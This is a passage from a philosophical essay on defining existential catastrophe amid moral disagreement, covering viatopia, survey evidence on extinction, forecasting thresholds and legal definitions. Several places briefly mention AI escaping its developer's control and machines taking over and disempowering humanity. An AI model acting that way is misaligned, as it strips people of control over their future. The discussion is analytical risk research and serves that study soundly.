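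A defender of Ord could reply that having technology leaves more choices open than lacking it. People who know how to farm can still choose to forage, but foragers who can never rebuild civilisation can't choose to farm. Even someone who cares only about nature may want an advanced civilisation to survive. Ord told Fitch that the brightening Sun will kill the biosphere in about a billion years unless somebody intervenes, and on Earth only humans have the potential to do that.

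This is a good reason to count the loss of technology as a loss of options, but technology also removes options. Foragers need large areas of land, which farmers and cities tend to take over, and foraging with a hospital within reach is different from living in a world where everyone forages. An account that includes the galaxies we might settle but leaves out the ways of life that would disappear is not neutral. An abstract definition can contain moral assumptions that even its author hasn't noticed. Cremer and Kemp see one advantage in Bostrom's more openly transhumanist wording, which is that readers can see its values and reject them.

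### A waystation

A more recent proposal tries to describe the position from which humanity should make its choice. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), William MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for an intermediate stage from which society is heading towards a near-best future, without specifying what that future would contain. He compares us to travellers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where to go but do know that they should climb to higher ground and look around. The Long Reflection is one version of viatopia, but there could be others.

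MacAskill contrasts the idea with two alternatives. Utopians decide what the perfect society is and aim for it. But the utopias of earlier generations mostly look horrible to us, and he expects ours to look just as bad to our descendants. "Protopians" solve the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks this won't be enough if superintelligent machines create many huge problems at once, because people will need some way to decide which to solve first.

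MacAskill borrows an idea from the philosopher John Rawls to describe viatopia without describing the destination. Rawls's "primary goods" are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, possibly including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. His list, which he calls provisional, would also include conditions that help a society steer well, such as keeping a wide variety of futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values and organising debate so that better arguments win over time.

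This requires more than keeping options open, since a society could have every option and still be about to choose a dreadful one. But the extra conditions are more controversial. The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that Rawls's primary goods help with some plans of life more than others, and the same is true of MacAskill's. Material abundance is far more useful to people who want to fill the galaxy than to people who want to live simply. And someone who thinks that scripture has already settled the most important questions won't want to settle them again by argument.

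MacAskill's definition also refers to a near-best future, but we can apply it without knowing what that future contains. If an existential catastrophe were the permanent loss of any chance of reaching viatopia, we could recognise extinction as one without having a particular future in mind. The contented world with a single religion would probably count as one too, because its people have permanently stopped reconsidering their values. They would object that they don't need viatopia because they already live in a near-best future.

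## Can the category be used in science and policy despite moral disagreement?

A government deciding how much to spend on preventing engineered pandemics can't wait for everyone to agree on whether a contented world with a single religion would be a disaster. It could consider only outcomes that nearly everyone rejects, replace the moral question with a number, such as how many people would die, or judge outcomes by one moral standard and openly state which one.

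### Outcomes that nearly everyone rejects

Bostrom thinks people with very different moral views have reasons to prevent existential catastrophes. He cites loyalty to humanity's shared project and the duty to pass on an inheritance. He also points out that a catastrophe would frustrate many strong preferences, which matters to anyone who thinks it is good for people to get what they want. Those who think informed public debate should decide policy have a reason too, if most people would favour prevention after such a debate. Many religious people would expect God to be displeased if we destroyed his creation. Bostrom also argues that if a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, then killing everybody is presumably wrong.

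All of these are good reasons to prevent a war that kills everyone, but they support the rest of Bostrom's category much less consistently. The argument from genocide doesn't apply to a society that stagnates permanently without anyone dying early. If people like living in that society, its stagnation frustrates few of their preferences. A believer who thinks it a sin to destroy God's creation may not mind if humanity never settles another star system, and may be horrified by the changes to human nature that Bostrom thinks could be very desirable. An appeal to public debate would support whatever people decided to favour, which Bostrom can only predict.

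Drawing up Cremer and Kemp's list of dystopias that most theories of value reject requires deciding how to count the theories. Philosophers can easily invent new versions of utilitarianism, and doing so shouldn't give utilitarians more votes. People are easier to count, and Cremer and Kemp want to use surveys and citizens' assemblies to find out which futures people want.

A researcher could then define an existential catastrophe as any permanent outcome that at least 90 per cent of people in every region of the world would reject after discussing it. She could apply this definition by reporting other people's judgements, without judging any outcome herself. She would still have to defend the figure of 90 per cent and the decision to give everyone an equal say. The list of catastrophes would also change with public opinion. If a dictator persuaded 11 per cent of people in one region that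 his rule should last for ever, his permanent rule would no longer count as a catastrophe. The researcher could prevent this by fixing the list now, but then people alive today would decide for everyone who comes later.

### Losing everyone and losing nearly everyone

Extinction deserves its own category only if people think it is much worse than a disaster that leaves survivors. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He predicted that most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. The psychologists Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019).

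They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said it would. In their main experiment, 1,251 British participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. They used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible.

Participants first ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dead or that between 80 and 100 per cent dead. If the number of deaths matters most, the first difference is four times the second. If the loss of humanity's future matters most, the second is greater, because only extinction ends that future. Schubert and colleagues say that people who choose the second difference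 find extinction "uniquely bad".

They divided the participants at random into five groups. One group saw the plain version, and each of the others saw a version with a single theme changed:

- **Zebras.** The catastrophe kills 80 or 100 per cent of the world's zebras instead of its people.
- **Sterility.** The catastrophe kills nobody, but leaves 80 or 100 per cent of people unable to have children.
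- **Reminder.** The text asks participants to consider the long-term consequences, and points out that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future.
- **Very good future.** If anyone survives, humanity lives on for a very long time in a world better than today's "in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They also ran two of its versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

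| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

As Parfit expected, most of the public thought, in the plain version, that the deaths of the first 80 per cent made a greater difference than the deaths of the remaining 20 per cent. Most of the respondents who work to reduce existential risk, or at least care most about it, disagreed. This second group was small and recruited from a newsletter and social media groups, so it can't represent everyone in the field. But the gap is so wide that these people's views are a poor guide to what the public thinks.

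Schubert and colleagues infer that people focus on the victims. More participants notice that a species is ending when the victims are zebras, or when the cause is sterility and nobody dies. The evidence from the sterility case is weaker, because its effect among American participants was too small to be statistically significant.

The description of a very good future had the largest effect. Among the British participants, it raised the figure to 77 per cent, against 50 per cent for the reminder alone. The researchers attribute the difference to the quality of the future. This is probably right, but the two texts differed in other ways. The reminder said that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe, whereas the description said that it did. Only the description mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some participants may have been responding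 to these differences.

The percentages also leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in some other order, including about a third of the students who saw the plain version. The effect is still very large if we count all the British participants. Of those who saw the plain version, 19 per cent found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 67 per cent of those who read about the very good future.

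So whether people think extinction is uniquely bad depends heavily on the future they expect it to prevent. The earlier survey of 183 Americans supports this, because those who expected a better future also thought extinction was worse. However, the researchers described a world much better than ours without asking whether an even better one was possible, so participants didn't have to imagine the best possible future.

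Schubert and colleagues suggest that people might find extinction uniquely bad if they reflected more. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to see it that way. But after the reminder, half of the British participants and 61 per cent of the Americans still thought the first 80 per cent of deaths made the greater difference. A person can think carefully about the distant future and still care more about six billion people already alive.

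More recent surveys in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) also found that most people think extinction would be bad. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66 to 70 per cent said that extinction in the next hundred years would be bad, 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither. The Chinese sample had only 143 people, and the main surveys did not repeat the comparison between extinction and near-extinction. Most participants assumed that extinction would involve a great deal of suffering, though on average they thought it would be bad even without any.

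So agreement is far from universal even on extinction. A rule that required 90 per cent of people to reject an outcome would leave extinction off the list, unless discussion changed many minds.

### Counting the dead

Forecasters need definitions that people with different values can apply in the same way. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) estimated the chances of disasters and tried to change one another's minds. The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population within five years, and extinction as a fall in population to below 5,000.

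The median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and of extinction at 6 per cent. The median superforecaster put them at 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The tournament ended in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so both groups may think differently now.

People who disagree about humanity's future can still apply these definitions, because doing so only requires counting. But the organisers had to choose the cut-offs, and these leave out some outcomes that many people would want to include. If a series of famines killed 1.5 billion people at a steady rate over thirty years, about 250 million would die in any five-year period. That is below the threshold of 10 per cent of the world's population, or about 800 million people, so the famines wouldn't count as a catastrophe under the tournament's definition. Neither would a permanent dictatorship that killed few of its subjects.

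The limit of 5,000 also counts some recoveries as extinctions. If 4,000 people survived a nuclear war and their descendants filled the Earth again, humanity would have gone extinct under this definition, but it would not have if 6,000 survived and could never rebuild. This hardly matters to a forecaster who thinks both cases are very unlikely, but it matters more to someone who judges a catastrophe by whether humanity recovers.

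The research group AI Impacts used a broader description in a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 per cent. Those asked about such an outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI gave a median answer of 10 per cent.

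This wording covers a world in which machines have taken over and people live on without any say in their future. But each researcher must judge whether that world is "similarly severe" to extinction. Someone who thinks benevolent machines would govern better than we do might not consider their rule severe, and might leave it out of the estimate. We can't tell how much of a 5 per cent estimate is for extinction. The question is also unclear about whether a human dictator who used AI to control everyone else would have disempowered the species or only most of its members.

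People easily lose track of such differences. Journalists have reported Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years as the chance of extinction. Cremer and Kemp cite a New Yorker article as an example.

Ord may have been more pessimistic than the tournament experts, but comparing his 17 per cent with their 6 per cent can't establish that, because his figure covers existential risk and theirs covers only extinction. If the experts had also thought there was an 11 per cent chance of a permanent dystopia or collapse that wasn't followed by extinction this century, their total would have matched his. Bostrom's remark in 2013 that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent were fairly typical also concerns existential risk, not extinction alone. These figures are now old, and nobody should use any of them as an estimate of the danger today without checking what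 its author meant to count.

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Ord's permanent dystopias are therefore not existential catastrophes under this definition. The Act uses a second term, global catastrophic risk, for events serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation on a global scale. A worldwide dictatorship could count, but officials would have to decide what harms a civilisation or sets it back. They would face the same disagreement as Bostrom and his critics if they had to decide whether a permanent halt to technological progress qualifies.

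California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, uses much smaller numbers. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular kinds of behaviour by the model, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

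A catastrophe in the tournament needed about 16 million times as many deaths as one under California's law. The low threshold makes sense in a law that sets which dangers companies must plan for and report, since the state wants to act long before anything threatens humanity. But the definition covers only single incidents. If AI systems helped a government take permanent control of its people through thousands of small and mostly bloodless steps, each step might fall outside the definition. The billion-dollar threshold also involves a value judgement, because it treats an incident that injures nobody as equally worth reporting as one that kills 51 people. Legislators might defend that judgement, but they couldn't justify it by counting deaths and damage alone.

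Thresholds partly address one of Cremer and Kemp's complaints, that the usual definitions are too vague for other researchers to repeat a risk assessment. They ask how severe the destruction of humanity's potential has to be, how certain we must be that it is permanent, and how probable a danger must be before it counts as an existential risk. A limit of 5,000 survivors specifies the severity, but not whether a disaster with a one in a million chance of reducing the population that far counts as an existential risk.

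They also distrust the line between existential risks and other global catastrophes, because nobody understands society well enough to know which disasters humanity would recover from. A drought might lead to a war, and the war to a pandemic. They would therefore ask how much climate change increases the probability of extinction, and by what routes, instead of asking whether it "is" an existential risk. This question needs no threshold except extinction, but it is much harder to answer because the researcher has to estimate the effect of climate change on every other danger.

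Agreement on a precise definition also doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. If there is a one in a thousand chance that their calculation contains a serious mistake, and a one in a hundred chance of disaster if it does, the possibility of a mistake alone contributes a risk of one in 100,000, ten thousand times their original figure. Bostrom points out that most of the risk from an apparently safe activity may come from such errors.

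### Saying which standard you are using

A researcher could name the moral standard she is using instead of looking for a definition that suits everyone. She would write that an outcome is "catastrophic relative to standard V" and explain what V is. Bostrom holds that every risk depends on a standard of evaluation. One possible standard he mentions is the preferences of a particular decision-maker, which would suit an adviser whose job is to help that person. He chooses an ethical standard because he wants to know what society's priorities ought to be.

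The philosopher Ernest Nagel defended this use of values in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He distinguished characterising, which is judging how far something meets a standard, from appraising, which is approving or disapproving of it. His example was anaemia. A physiologist who finds that an animal has too few red blood cells by a standard of health can call it anaemic without thinking that anaemia is bad, and she might even want an anaemic rat for an experiment.

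In the same way, an economist could work out which futures would be catastrophic on the total view even if she rejects it. She could also call a future catastrophic for a believer without sharing the belief. Readers who disagreed with the standard could still check her reasoning.

An invented forecast shows what this would add to a report. Suppose an assessor of the long-term future sees a 3 per cent chance of extinction, a 1 per cent chance of a police state that keeps most people in misery for hundreds of millions of years, and a 6 per cent chance of a comfortable plateau on Earth. She also sees a 2 per cent chance of a mixed future, in which trillions of people flourish across the galaxy but an enormous number of other minds suffer terribly. The remaining 88 per cent covers futures that nobody in the example would call a catastrophe.

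| Standard | Outcomes that count as catastrophes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity must survive | Extinction | 3% |
| Humanity must survive, and most people must not be miserable | Extinction, the police state | 4% |
| The total view, if the flourishing in the mixed future greatly outweighs the suffering | Extinction, the police state, the plateau | 10% |
| Nobody must cause suffering on an astronomical scale | The police state, the mixed future | 3% |

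The assessor could truthfully report the probability of catastrophe as 3, 4 or 10 per cent without changing her mind about what will happen. The 3 per cent in the first row and the 3 per cent in the last refer to different events, so without the labels, two readers might wrongly think they agree.

Some researchers already use a separate category, "s-risks", based on the last kind of standard. Knutsson, following the writer Tobias Baumann, explains s-risks as scenarios with severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than all the suffering in Earth's history. He counts a future with that much suffering as this type of disaster even if it also contains many fortunate lives. He notes that the literature lists large-scale space settlement as one of the things that make such suffering more likely. On Bostrom's account, however, permanently losing the ability to settle space would be a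 form of stagnation, and so an existential catastrophe. A treaty banning space settlement could therefore reduce s-risks and also be an existential catastrophe, and a government that only asked about "existential risk" might never learn of the conflict.

Labels work less well when the standard is hard to apply. Laboratories have an agreed method for counting red blood cells, but there is no such method for measuring the value of a civilisation. Two people who accept the total view may still disagree about whether insects or computers have experiences, and about how much misery cancels out a given amount of joy. A useful label would have to specify these details, as well as how large a loss counts as catastrophic and what to compare it with, so "on the total view" might need several pages of explanation. McDowell's argument about thick concepts also suggests that some evaluative words make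 sense only to people who share the outlook behind them. If so, an outsider may struggle to apply a standard such as "a godly society" at all.

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova discusses a similar difficulty with what she calls mixed claims in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018). "Unemployment reduces well-being" is a mixed claim because it states an empirical connection, but well-being can't be defined without a judgement about what is good for people. A researcher who measures well-being by asking people how satisfied they are has assumed that satisfaction is at least part of living well.

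"A nuclear war would increase the chance of an unrecoverable dystopia" has the same structure. A historian or climate scientist could provide evidence for it, but only after someone had decided what makes a society a dystopia. "A nuclear war would increase the chance that fewer than 5,000 people survive" isn't a mixed claim, although anyone who investigated it would probably do so because of their values.

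Alexandrova wants scientists to keep making mixed claims, since a science of well-being without them would no longer be about well-being. But she warns that researchers may overlook the values in their measures or impose them on people who don't share them. She recommends making the value judgements explicit, checking whether the results still hold when people disagree about those judgements, and consulting the people the research concerns.

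In the invented forecast, the police state counts as a catastrophe on three of the four standards, and would count on the first if it also led to extinction. The plateau counts on only one. A researcher who followed Alexandrova's advice would report both facts, and the government could give more attention to the police state, since its classification depends less on the choice of standard. Cremer and Kemp's warning about values hidden in abstract definitions supports the same advice. Consultation is harder here than in research on unemployment. Researchers can talk to the unemployed, but most of the people an existential catastrophe would affect don't exist yet.

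Bostrom suggests how to act when we don't know which standard is right. He imagines an event that would reduce biodiversity and have no other important effects on people or other beings that matter morally. Even if we don't know whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake, we have a reason to prefer that the event didn't happen if we are sure that the loss wouldn't be good and think it might be bad.

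This works because no standard in the example favours the loss. A permanent constitution that protects every religion is different, since a liberal thinks it would be very good and a theocrat thinks it would be very bad. We would have to decide how much confidence to place in each view, and perhaps how to compare a large gain on one with a large loss on the other. We could use labels to show exactly what the two disagreed about, but the government would still have to vote on the constitution.

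### Dividing the work

Cremer and Kemp think much of this trouble comes from asking one field to do several jobs. They propose separating the ethics of extinction and of different societies from the scientific study of global catastrophes and extinction. This is sensible for an engineered virus, whose dangers a virologist can study, but it is less clear where a bloodless and permanent dictatorship would belong. Ethicists could assess its merits, but somebody also has to estimate how likely it is. Cremer and Kemp note that existing definitions of a global catastrophe mostly refer to a large loss of life, such as 10 per cent of the population. If scientists kept to those definitions, nobody might study the probability of the dictatorship. If they widened the definitions to cover more than deaths, they would need to know which societies are bad enough to include.

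Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition of existential catastrophe might have advantages. She sees no clear advantage in it for dealing with moral disagreement. It could make the subject easier for scientists to discuss, since some of them discourage openly evaluative language, but she doubts that this is a good enough reason to construct such a definition. She recommends keeping the general concept evaluative and using it to choose particular events, which scientists can then study in more neutral terms. Her example is AI that locks some feature of society in place. A computer scientist could investigate whether AI could keep a government in power for a million years, and would not need to use the phrase "existential catastrophe" or have an opinion about the government.

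Researchers who followed Greaves and those who followed Cremer and Kemp might do nearly the same work in practice. Both would estimate the probability of events that they could describe without value judgements. But Greaves keeps an evaluative concept to explain why these events belong together, while Cremer and Kemp fear that a small group with unusual values will decide which events it covers. Greaves is right that someone has to choose what to study and will need values to do so. Cremer and Kemp's fear is also reasonable, given how differently the public and people devoted to reducing existential risk answered Schubert's plain question. If researchers stated their standard openly, others could see how they had chosen the events, and people with a different standard could ask for other events to be added.

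A descriptive definition can still be useful for a particular purpose. Greaves mentions that one could require a catastrophe to be irreversible, or to come from badly managed new technology. Each added requirement describes more precisely the dangers its author has in mind, but makes the definition narrower and more complicated. A ministry of technology might accept those drawbacks, but a philosopher comparing every possible disaster would not.

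The division works less well once research turns into policy. Cremer and Kemp accept that it can't be complete, because people can't judge whether a preventive measure is proportionate without discussing what sort of society it would create. In their example, from *The Precipice*, Ord considers AI the largest source of existential risk this century but recommends research into making advanced AI safe, not delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp suspect that he either thinks the technology is inevitable or wants it for what it could achieve. Someone else who accepted his estimate of the danger could consistently recommend a ban.

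Knutsson adds that it matters who would bear the risk. He thinks we may drive a little faster to get a badly injured stranger to hospital, even though this slightly endangers pedestrians, but we may not do so to make someone's pleasure more intense. He therefore argues that measures to prevent extinction should generally not increase the risk of severe, large-scale suffering. A total utilitarian might accept a small increase in that risk to secure a vast and happy future. The two could support different policies even if they agreed on every probability and on which outcomes would be extinction or mass suffering.

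People can also agree that an outcome would be terrible but disagree about how urgently to prevent it. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society, 63 per cent agreed. But when another American sample ranked eight issues by importance, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

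The low ranking can't be explained simply by people thinking that extinction is almost impossible. The median American estimate was a 5 per cent chance in the next hundred years, and the median Chinese estimate was 15 per cent. The median American said the chance would have to be 30 per cent for extinction to deserve the highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40 per cent. In another experiment, the researchers first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be for preventing it to come first. This lowered their median answer for human extinction to 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent among the other participants. But it didn't make them prioritise extinction more when they compared it with healthcare and other issues.

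Training participants in expected value for 10 to 15 minutes didn't either. The researchers suggest that people may have fairly fixed views about priorities, or may not know how to apply the training to extinction. They also acknowledge that participants may care more about relieving suffering now, a possibility they didn't study closely.

Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to help decide which risks to take, partly because they expect ordinary people to reject extreme sacrifices for the sake of a distant utopia. Bostrom expects that most people would come to support preventing existential catastrophe after reasonable deliberation. Both may be right, but an assembly that considered only extinction might make preventing it the government's first priority, then rank it several places lower if the same budget also had to pay for hospitals.
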